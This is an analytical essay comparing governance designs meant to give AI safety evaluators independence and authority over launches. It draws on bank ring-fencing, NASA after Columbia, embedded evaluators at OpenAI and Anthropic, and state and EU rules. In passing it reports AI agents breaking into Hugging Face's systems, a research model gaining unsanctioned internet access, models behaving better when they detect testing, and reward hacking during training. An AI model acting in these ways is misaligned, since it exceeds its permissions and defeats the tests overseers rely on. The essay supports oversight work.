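| | Ring-fenced bank | Evaluation company |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Banks with over £35 billion in core deposits and significant trading | Developers training models above a computing limit |
| Directors | At least half independent | At least half independent, and the parent can't remove them without the supervisor's consent |
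| Parent's instructions | Follow them unless they could breach the rules | Refuse any about test methods, length or findings |
| Income | Its own customers | A yearly fee that the supervisor sets and the developer pays in advance |
| Essential services | Suppliers can't cut it off because of trouble elsewhere in the group | The developer can't withdraw models, information or computing power |

The rule on the parent's instructions matters most. The law should require the evaluation company's directors to put accurate testing ahead of the parent's profits. Evaluators also shouldn't own shares in the developer or get bonuses for launches.

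The rule on essential services comes from the part of the bank rulebook that the PRA plans to delete. Banks may no longer need it, since other rules have the same effect, but an evaluation company would need it because the developer controls the model and often the computers it runs on. A manager at the developer could stop an awkward test by moving the chips to another project.

Reserved computing power would have side effects, as trapped deposits did. Evaluators are busiest before a launch, so their chips would often sit idle, and the developer would reasonably ask to use them. The company could lend them out if it had the right to take them back within a day. If the developer refused to return them, it would be breaking a contract that the supervisor could enforce.

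The company should also have savings in case the developer disputes the fee. Two months of overheads, the minimum for the banks' service companies, might run out before a court heard the case. If the company spent $120 million a year, a full year's reserve would be less than 1 percent of what Anthropic earns in a quarter.

The law would have to give the company's reports some effect. At a minimum, it should forbid a developer from releasing a model before the report is finished.

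Lawmakers could avoid much of ring-fencing's rigidity by deciding early which rules should be hard to change. The rules on directors, money and access could go in the statute, because the reasons for them won't change much from one model to the next. The list of required tests should go in the supervisor's rulebook, since a list from 2024 would already be badly out of date. If ministers granted an emergency exemption, as they did for HSBC, they should have to publish it with an end date.

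An AI supervisor would still face pressure to promote growth. The PRA's main job is to keep banks safe, but it also has a legal duty to promote competitiveness and growth, and it cites that duty as a reason to delete the rules on shared services. An AI supervisor with a similar duty would repeatedly hear that loosening the rules slightly would help domestic developers compete. Parliament could leave growth out of the supervisor's duties, so that ministers who wanted to reduce testing to promote growth would have to propose it themselves.

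## Should safety research be moved, or only the power to decide?

A ring-fenced evaluation company would take safety testers out of the AI developer and give them their own board. This would protect them from some revenue pressure, but it might cut them off from the people who build the models. A less drastic option is to leave researchers where they are and move only the power to decide, so that nobody responsible for a launch date can shorten a test or waive a safety rule. This looks like the better choice for safety research that needs the newest models. NASA tried a version of it after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. AI developers adopted some similar measures in 2026, but mostly left the final decision with their own executives.

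### Central and divisional laboratories

Large companies have long had to decide whether to run one central laboratory or put researchers in each business division. A divisional laboratory is close to its customers, but its manager has little reason to pay for work that mainly helps another division. A central laboratory can do that work without bargaining over who pays.

In *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, Argyres and Silverman (2004) predicted that central laboratories would therefore have more influence on later technology. They tested this on about 70 large American companies that did a lot of research. According to Eklund (2018), they used the number of staff in corporate and divisional laboratories to estimate roughly what percentage of each company's research was centralized. They measured influence by how often later patents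 cited each company's patents, and in how many fields. Companies with centralized research had a larger and broader influence. The evidence that their inventors also drew on a wider range of technologies was mixed.

A company with ambitious scientific plans might both build a central laboratory and get influential patents, without one causing the other. Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2019) acknowledge that studies of this kind had shown only static associations. Their follow-up found that centralizing research brought inventors in different parts of a company into closer contact, which could plausibly explain how it leads to more influential patents.

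In *The Organization of R&D in American Corporations*, Arora, Belenzon and Rios also found that centralized research was broader and more scientific. But companies with decentralized research had faster sales growth and higher market values, even though they spent less on research and got fewer patents per dollar. This may be partly because companies that grow through acquisitions tend to be decentralized anyway. Still, an executive who wants to please investors could reasonably conclude from these figures that researchers should work in the product divisions.

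Patent counts, like counts of papers, are evidence only about the freedom to explore.

### Separate units that meet at the top

In a 2004 Harvard Business Review article, Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman looked for a way to separate new work from old without isolating it. They examined 35 attempts at breakthrough innovations in nine industries. In 15 of these, the company gave the project its own unit, with its own staff and methods, but kept it under the senior managers who ran the established business. More than 90 percent of these 15 projects met their goals, compared with about a quarter of the seven projects run inside existing departments and none of the 13 with other kinds of teams.

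The sample is small, and companies may have given this structure to the projects they already believed in. The advice also needs changing for safety work. At USA Today, one of the successes, the publisher got the newspaper, website and television units to cooperate partly by replacing their separate bonuses with one that depended on growth across all three. A bonus like that would give safety evaluators a financial reason to want products launched. The head of a separate safety team could still attend the executives' meetings, but she would need some other way to get their attention, such as a rule that every launch requires her signature.

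### What Xerox did with PARC

Xerox PARC is the usual example of the risk of putting research far from headquarters. Xerox, based in Connecticut, founded the research center in Palo Alto in 1970. By 1973 PARC's researchers had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen. Xerox never brought it to the mass market, and Apple took up many of the same ideas after its staff visited PARC in 1979. *Fumbling the Future*, by Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander (1988), recounts this history.

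Later writers have judged Xerox less harshly. In *Dealers of Lightning* (1999), Michael Hiltzik points out that PARC also developed the laser printer, which earned enough to pay for the laboratory many times over. Xerox also launched the Star, a computer based on the Alto, in 1981, but it cost more than $16,000 and an office needed several. Henry Chesbrough studied 35 projects that left Xerox's laboratories and argued that most of the successful ones had to find a business model unlike Xerox's. So Xerox would probably have failed with many of these inventions even if the researchers had worked next door to its sales staff.

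The laser printer reached the market because it suited a company that sold copiers. AI companies will probably choose which safety research to use in the same way. Product teams will happily adopt a method that makes a chatbot follow instructions better, wherever it was developed, but executives can ignore a finding that would delay a launch even if the researcher works in the same office.

PARC's work also served the public better than it served Xerox's shareholders, since people got better computers from Apple. If a distant safety laboratory invents a good way to detect deceptive models, it doesn't matter much which developer uses it first. But a warning about one model helps only if it reaches someone who can hold that model back, and the warning may be out of date within months.

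### What safety researchers would lose by leaving

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests at that stage couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Many dangers also depend on how the company monitors the model and responds to warnings, which an outsider can't learn by testing the model. Apollo was preparing to work inside developers, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

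Safety researchers also need some influence over training. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo describes earlier work with OpenAI showing that models can increasingly favor what the grader rewards over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning continues. Researchers can see this change only by comparing versions from different stages of training. To correct it, they have to persuade the people who choose the rewards.

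Theoretical work, and methods that researchers can test on downloadable models, could move elsewhere fairly easily. Tests of unreleased models and changes to training would be harder to move, which is partly why Google's responsibility staff objected to being moved.

### Bengio's case for leaving

Bengio thinks safety researchers should leave the companies. In his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), he argues that safety efforts inside the companies aren't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He also rejects the argument that each company must win because it is the only one that would use the technology morally.

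He also doubts that people inside can judge their own position fairly. He writes that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon described colleagues who thought there was a decent chance of losing control of AI, but had accepted the race and were concentrating on making their own work as safe as possible. A new reporting line wouldn't do much about that, because a researcher with a veto might still talk herself out of using it.

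Bengio concedes that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. He offers his own laboratory, LawZero, as an alternative, but he was also recruiting, so he isn't a neutral adviser. He reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, about ten times its original yearly budget. This partly answers the objection that laboratories without products have too little money to matter, but LawZero still can't inspect the internals of the leading companies' models.

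If many safety-minded people took his advice, those left behind would probably object less to a rushed launch. But a resignation can also embolden those who stay. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned, key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning.

Joe Benton chose a middle option when he left Anthropic's safety team for METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that he left because competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. METR's staff have since been working inside Anthropic, so an evaluator who moves to METR may keep some of the access she would lose at LawZero.

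Bengio's advice is most persuasive for researchers whose work doesn't depend on unreleased models. An evaluator who leaves loses access to the information that made her objections valuable. She would do more good if she could stay and someone with authority had to respond to her objections.

### Who could waive a safety rule at NASA?

Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing soon after launch. Foam had struck another shuttle in October 2002, but managers hadn't classified that strike as an anomaly they had to resolve before flying again. During Columbia's flight, engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing, but managers didn't get any.

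A safety team can face severe schedule pressure even in an organization that sells nothing. NASA, for example, wanted to complete a major stage of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and the Columbia accident investigation board found that this date had influenced managers' decisions.

The board traced part of the problem to the shuttle program being responsible for its own budget and schedule while also having the power to waive its own technical requirements. The program had granted waivers for 3,233 of 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

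In August 2003 the board recommended an independent engineering authority that NASA's headquarters would fund directly. The authority would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". It would set technical standards, decide which events counted as anomalies and verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. The program would keep its own engineers, but only the authority could grant its managers a waiver from a requirement.

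### How NASA carried out the recommendation

NASA gave this power to its chief engineer, who delegated it to experts known as technical warrant holders. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in April 2005, soon replaced this system with one that gave technical authority to the engineering and safety organizations at NASA's field centers, with the line of authority running through the center directors. The engineers still didn't report to the program manager, and their funding was separate from the program's. But field centers depend on big programs for work and jobs, so the new arrangement was less independent than the board had wanted.

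NASA's later rules require the technical authority to agree before a program accepts a remaining safety risk. The people who would be in danger, such as the astronauts, must also consent. AI developers have nothing comparable for the public. But NASA's rules have a large exception. If a project manager and a technical authority disagree, the manager may proceed "at risk" while their superiors resolve the dispute, as long as the superiors know about it.

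In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against the next shuttle launch because foam could damage the shuttle. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because waiting would have squeezed more flights into the years before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. Scolese and O'Connor didn't appeal, because the crew could take shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. It launched on July 4 and returned safely.

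One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But everyone could see who had objected, why, and who had decided to launch anyway. No comparable record is public for GPT-4o.

Reviewers thought the authority could work but might not last. An outside task group accepted NASA's plan for it in 2005, before much of the authority was in operation. The same year, Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at MIT simulated how the authority might develop. In many runs it kept risk low for a long time, but in others it lost influence, partly because success made an accident seem unlikely.

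Congress's auditors at GAO found a case of such erosion in 2017. In the program building NASA's new Moon rocket and capsule, technical authority still existed, but managers had made some of the officials who held it responsible for cost and schedule too. GAO noted that the Columbia board had warned against combining these roles, and it recommended that NASA separate them.

### What an AI developer could copy

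An AI developer could leave its evaluators beside the people who build its models and put a small, separate office in charge of waivers. A team would need the office's permission to skip or shorten a test, or to continue without a required safeguard. The office would need its own budget and enough computing power to check other people's results, and its staff couldn't receive launch bonuses. NASA set up a separate engineering center in 2003 partly to get independent tests of a program's claims.

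An AI authority would have fewer standards to measure models against than NASA's engineers had for a shuttle part. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A good test score may mean only that training taught the model to do well on that test. She worries that people are discussing audits before anyone has worked out what auditors should check.

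The office would therefore spend much of its time judging arguments, and a confident executive might often win them. Procedural rules would be easier to defend, because anyone can check whether a test ended early.

### OpenAI's pauses and reviews

OpenAI moved partway toward such a system in 2026. On August 18, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was slowing development, citing the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some frontier training and shifted resources toward safety. In a second, broader pause from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI says it stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

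OpenAI conducts reviews before internal use and release, and has also begun to use safety cases, in which a developer argues from evidence that the risk of going ahead is acceptable. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyze than aircraft or nuclear plants.

A nuclear operator usually has to persuade a regulator to accept its safety case. At OpenAI, the company's own executives accept the safety case, unless the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee intervenes. The reviews should still help, because they require someone to decide whether a training run should continue. They are weaker than NASA's system because the people who decide can also be responsible for the product.

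### Outside evaluators with a desk inside

AI developers have also begun to let outsiders work in their offices. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

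Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's access but not its authority, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change.

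Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially. METR fits this description well because it relies on donations and doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. The consulting firm Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, fits less clearly because it has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 and earns money by helping clients use Claude.

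OpenAI's embedded assessors work under tighter limits. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave, describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026). For six weeks, its staff can examine a handful of models and selected tests for deception and manipulation. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves the Transluce employees who take part. Transluce says this isn't employee-like access.

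The four arrangements at OpenAI differ considerably. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which analyzes what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like contracting. Goodfire's work may be useful, but it isn't much of a check on the company.

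| | Who can stop what | Who pays | Who can edit or delay publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviews and pauses | Executives can stop training, internal use or release; the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic | METR can stop nothing | METR pays its staff; Anthropic provides equipment and access | Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories but can't veto |
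| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce can stop nothing but can appeal to the Foundation's safety committee | Transluce pays its staff; OpenAI pays for computing power | OpenAI can seek redactions and a delay; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious weakness. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers, it couldn't tell the public. But it would give its full, unredacted report to the Foundation's safety committee, which has the power to halt a release. In that respect, OpenAI's arrangement is better than Anthropic's. METR sees more at Anthropic and can publish more freely, but its agreement doesn't give it a comparable route to an outside body that can stop a release.

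Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, as Mowshowitz explains. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because the conclusion is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers when these limits have affected its work, which is better than silence, but readers still won't know what an employee was worried about.

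Altman promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. If assessors find that a model shouldn't launch, any delay in publishing that finding should also delay the launch.

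### What METR found at Anthropic

On October 20, 2026, METR published an early example of what outsiders can learn. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what their developers intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

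They did this without employee-like access, which Anthropic offered only after they had agreed to the work. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, but that was enough to change their view of the company. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, and it did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but giving companies such a right is still a poor rule for the future, because a company could use it to suppress a more critical review.

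METR had much more information for its next review, which covered Anthropic's claims about AI that speeds up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But it thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This disagreement is more useful than a general complaint about safety culture, because a company sets such a threshold to know when to take more precautions.

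METR published the second review on November 5, nearly four months after the date its assessment covered. Anthropic could have trained and used newer models in the meantime, and METR's agreement gave it no power to prevent this. With better access, reviewers can tell the public that a company may have misjudged a threshold, but someone still needs the power to act on that warning while it applies to the company's current model.

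### Did the pauses show that companies can restrain themselves?

OpenAI's pauses are evidence of self-restraint. No law forced it to stop training and, as far as anyone has reported, neither did its charity. According to Cotra, Anthropic also reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety. An executive with the power to order a pause can also act faster than a committee.

But both of OpenAI's pauses followed an accident or a loss of control. OpenAI had earlier warnings, but it kept testing after the suspicious activity in June and resumed soon after the server crash in July. It announced its first pause six weeks later, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

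Astra is a partial exception. OpenAI also cited Astra's preliminary test results in August, before the model's release, so its thresholds had some effect before that particular capability caused harm. We can't tell whether the results would have led to a pause without the Hugging Face incident.

The pauses may also have been easier than usual. In September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Chips that aren't training a new model can sometimes serve paying customers. Nobody has shown that this influenced the decision. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors by pausing, which could be true even if the shortage made pausing easier. A longer pause in a year with spare computing power and no public alarm would be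 a harder test of its restraint.

NASA behaved in much the same way, though it had no investors. It grounded the shuttles for more than two years after the Columbia accident, but it had kept flying after the foam strike of October 2002. Executives and agency heads can usually stop once the danger is obvious. An independent authority is most useful earlier, when a manager with a deadline has to decide whether a strange event is an anomaly or just another problem to fix before launch.

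OpenAI doesn't seem to expect developers to keep restraining themselves on their own. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company has proposed shared rules requiring every developer to show adequate safeguards before passing certain levels of capability, since a company that holds back alone can fall behind. The proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check, so nobody can yet say whether it would have required a pause in early July.

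## What would each design do when a launch date meets an unfinished safety test?

Suppose a developer has revenue of $17 billion a quarter, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. It has announced a launch date for a new model that should raise revenue by 10 percent. A week before the launch, its evaluators ask for three more weeks because the model seems to behave better when it detects that it's being tested. Granting the request would cost the company about $130 million in sales for each week of delay, or about $390 million in all. The lost profit would be smaller, since the company wouldn't have to pay for computers to serve the model during those weeks.

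### When is the delay worth it?

Someone who cares about both harm and money should delay the launch if

*reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm > cost of the delay × weight on revenue*

A weight of 1 means a dollar of the company's revenue matters as much as a dollar of harm to anyone else, and a weight of 0.1 means it matters a tenth as much.

Suppose a serious accident would do $50 billion of harm. At full weight, the delay is worth it if it lowers the accident's probability by more than about 0.8 percentage points ($390 million divided by $50 billion). At one-tenth weight, a reduction of about 0.08 points is enough. These figures only illustrate the rule. Nobody knows what such an accident would cost, and the worst could cost far more than $50 billion.

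A test lowers the risk only if it finds something and the company responds. Say there is a 2 percent chance that the model has a flaw that would cause the accident, and three more weeks would give the evaluators an even chance of finding it. If the company would certainly fix the flaw, the delay lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, and even someone who puts full weight on revenue should wait. If there is only an even chance that the company would act on the finding, the reduction is 0.5 points, which is worth $250 million. At full weight the company should then launch on time, and at one-tenth weight it should wait. (Perversely, a company that tends to ignore bad results has less reason to wait for them.)

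The rule leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- If a rival launches during the delay and takes 1 percent of the developer's customers for a year, the developer loses another $680 million. At full weight, the break-even reduction rises to about 2.1 percentage points.
- Most of the harm would fall on other people. If the company expected to pay only a tenth of the $50 billion, and its executives counted only the company's own losses, they would need a reduction of about 7.8 points.
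- The evaluators might honestly say that the reduction is somewhere between 0.1 and 2 points. Whoever picks the number from that range more or less makes the decision.
- Customers also lose three weeks of a better model, and revenue is only a crude measure of what they lose.

### Running the case through the designs

The case with a reduction of 0.5 points is the most useful one for comparing designs, because the answer depends on who decides.

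With a protected budget, the evaluators can afford to keep testing, but the chief executive still sets the date. She knows the test results and the sales forecast, and shareholders will ask her about the $390 million lost to a delay. If she gives that revenue full weight, she launches. If the budget includes reserved chips that let the evaluators finish in one week, the delay costs only $130 million and she should wait. Extra chips wouldn't help with dangers that people find only by spending time with a model.

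An information barrier leaves the same chief executive in charge but may give her better evidence. Evaluators who know about the $390 million might report a reduction of 0.5 points when they would otherwise have reported 1. If the barrier keeps them from learning about it, they report 1 point, the benefit comes to $500 million, and she should wait. The barrier makes no difference if they would have given an honest estimate anyway.

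A research subsidiary usually couldn't stop the launch, because its parent would hold the rights to the model. If a UK subsidiary held the rights, its directors could finish the test before the parent removed them, because a vote to remove them requires 28 days' notice, a week longer than the test. But many subsidiaries' articles let the parent dismiss directors faster. The directors' duty to serve the parent would also make it harder for them to delay the launch.

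Under a nonprofit owner like OpenAI's, the safety committee can halt the release and has to ignore shareholders' losses, so it should grant the three weeks. It probably would even if its members quietly counted the charity's own loss, because a charity that owns 26 percent of the company bears about $100 million of the cost, well below the $250 million benefit. But part-time committee members might not hear about the request in the week before launch. Anthropic's trust would be less likely to help, because it can do little except choose directors.

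A laboratory without products has no launch date and no sales to lose. If it spends $1 billion a year, a three-week delay costs about $58 million, and it should wait for the safety test even if it gives that cost full weight. Its first release would be a much harder test of this design.

The ring-fenced evaluation company is the only design that makes the chief executive's opinion irrelevant, because the law forbids a release before the report is finished. The same rule would also enforce delays that cost more than they are worth. If the three-week delay lowered the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, the benefit would be $5 million and the developer would still lose $390 million. The evaluators therefore need the power to end a test early when they have learned enough.

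A separate waiver office could make that judgment case by case. Its staff can know the cost of the delay without losing any money themselves, so they will probably give revenue fairly little weight and refuse to shorten the test. A chief executive could still overrule them, as NASA's administrator overruled his chief engineer, but she would have to sign the decision.

| Design | Which of the five decisions leave the product side | Who decides on the three weeks | What they know | Who loses the money | Who can override |
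|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected budget | Safety funding | Chief executive | Results and sales forecast | Company, and the laboratory if its budget follows revenue | Board |
| Research subsidiary | None, unless its articles or contracts name them | Parent | Sales forecast, and results the subsidiary shares | Parent | Parent's board |
| Nonprofit owner (OpenAI's version) | Test length, training and internal use, release, if the committee steps in | Executives, unless the safety committee steps in | The committee knows what the company tells it | Shareholders, including the charity | The charity's full board |
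| No products | All five, until there is something to sell | Founders | Results and remaining cash | Investors or donors | Founders, by changing the plan; backers, by withholding money |
| Information barrier | None | Chief executive | Results and sales forecast; evaluators know only the results | Company | Board |
| Ring-fenced evaluation company | Funding of tests, test length, release; training and internal use if the law lists them | Evaluation company | Results and planned uses | Developer | Ministers or legislature |
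| Separate decision authority | Test length, training and internal use, release | Waiver office | Results, and possibly the cost | Company | Chief executive, on the record |

The designs protect publication least. In most of them, the developer could launch on time and never tell its customers that the evaluators had wanted three more weeks to finish the test.

### The same model with no launch

Now suppose the developer doesn't plan to sell the model yet, but wants its researchers to start using it on Monday to write code and run experiments for the next one. The evaluators again ask for three weeks.

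The delay still costs the company money, even though no customer is waiting. If it makes the successor arrive a week later, and the successor would also have added 10 percent to revenue, the company loses about $130 million. The break-even reduction at full weight is then about 0.26 points, so with a reduction of 0.5 points even a revenue-minded executive should wait. But she may never get to make that decision, because internal use can begin when an engineer changes a setting, without the date and announcement that come with a launch.

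An information barrier does little when a model is intended for internal use, because there is no launch date to hide and the colleagues who want the model may sit next to the evaluators. A laboratory without products loses much of its advantage, since its researchers want a better research assistant as much as researchers elsewhere do. A protected safety budget could add to the pressure, because safety researchers will want to use the new model too. The evaluation company and the waiver office can help only if their rules require approval before internal use begins.

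Anthropic recently slowed down before any launch. In an essay of November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its models against theft and improve their alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This is better evidence of self-restraint than OpenAI's pauses, which followed accidents or a loss of control. But the delay may have set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because its other research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the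 Frontier, Part 2"*).

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. That would give the evaluators in this case two of their three weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. Lifland is less harsh. He predicts that if Anthropic kept to the wait as AI took over AI research, the full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and its executives can end it.

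### What the EU's Code requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, goes further toward separation than the American state laws. A developer that signs may develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. So it couldn't openly launch with a required test unfinished. But the developer sets the criteria, and its executives could decide the assessment was complete without the extra three weeks.

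The Code also calls for each developer to define who is responsible for these risks, and describes one arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough. Under this arrangement, a board committee oversees the whole system. An executive such as a chief risk officer, who can't also be responsible for research or product development, monitors it and conducts risk assessments. This separates authority, but only partially, because the heads of research and product still manage the risks and the arrangement doesn't give the risk officer a veto. A developer may choose a different arrangement.

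The board has to oversee whether the people responsible for risk get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, but the Code sets no minimum for any of these. It mentions "sufficient independence" for risk assessment staff and a ban on retaliating against people who report dangers to the authorities only as examples of a healthy risk culture.

Some of the Code's deadlines are also flexible around launches. If the AI Office, which enforces these rules, thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit its full safety report up to 15 business days late, but it must provide an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The extension is three weeks at most, as long as the evaluators wanted in the launch case. It applies only to the report, not to the testing, but the regulator may not see all the evidence until customers already have the model. The Code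 also has a provision that matches OpenAI's exemption from updating a safety report when a stronger model is less than a month away.

Following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that a developer has complied with the AI Act (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice*, 2025). The AI Office could therefore, in principle, object to a developer whose risk officer had the right title but no influence.

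### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 works mostly through disclosure. Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI* explains that developers must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks and govern internal use of their models. Large developers must also give employees a way to report dangers anonymously, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that the law requires internal governance systems too. But a company can apparently still leave the final decision on a launch to an executive responsible for sales.

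New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*). They must also publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Earlier drafts included outside audits and whistleblower protections, but legislators left both out of the final version (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

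The duty to follow a published framework is the most useful part for the launch case. If the developer had promised to test every new model for six weeks, stopping after three would break the law. But the developer writes the framework and has a good reason to leave out the number of weeks. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring every framework to state a minimum testing period and name the person who can waive it.

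Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) argues that transparency alone is no longer enough, although the company supported several state laws that rely on it.

### What happens when the time runs out?

OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, also from June 2026, would require a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate powerful models before release. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that the center couldn't block a launch, and that a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. If the test were unfinished on the launch date, the model would still come out on time.

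Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the center's capacity to keep up with new models. It would also give developers little reason to help speed up a slow evaluation. Eight days later Anthropic published a plan that would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. That would give the tests more force, but a short-staffed agency could then hold up harmless models for months. A good law would pay for enough evaluators and let them clear low-risk models early.

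Liability could strengthen either plan by changing who pays for an accident. If courts made the developer pay for all $50 billion of harm, an executive who cared only about the company's losses would delay the launch to reduce the risk of an accident by 0.8 percentage points, instead of requiring a reduction of 7.8. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough alone. One reason is that a bankrupt company can't pay for a catastrophe.

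### A waiting period for everyone

A developer that waits alone may lose customers to rivals that don't. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that disclosed Anthropic's training delay, outlines legislation that would apply to all frontier developers in the United States. The legislation would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the period.

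The wait applies to research, so it wouldn't postpone the launch in the first case. It would help a great deal in the second, because evaluators who wanted three weeks before internal use would get more than eight, and no executive would have to explain to investors why a domestic rival had moved faster. But the wait might slightly increase the pressure to launch, because selling the model would be one of the few things the developer could still do with it. Amodei also wants mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases, training and internal use, which could apply to the launch too.

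Lifland expects a 60-to-90-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, assuming the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's wording would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. He argued that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of such rules, while the many companies making small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

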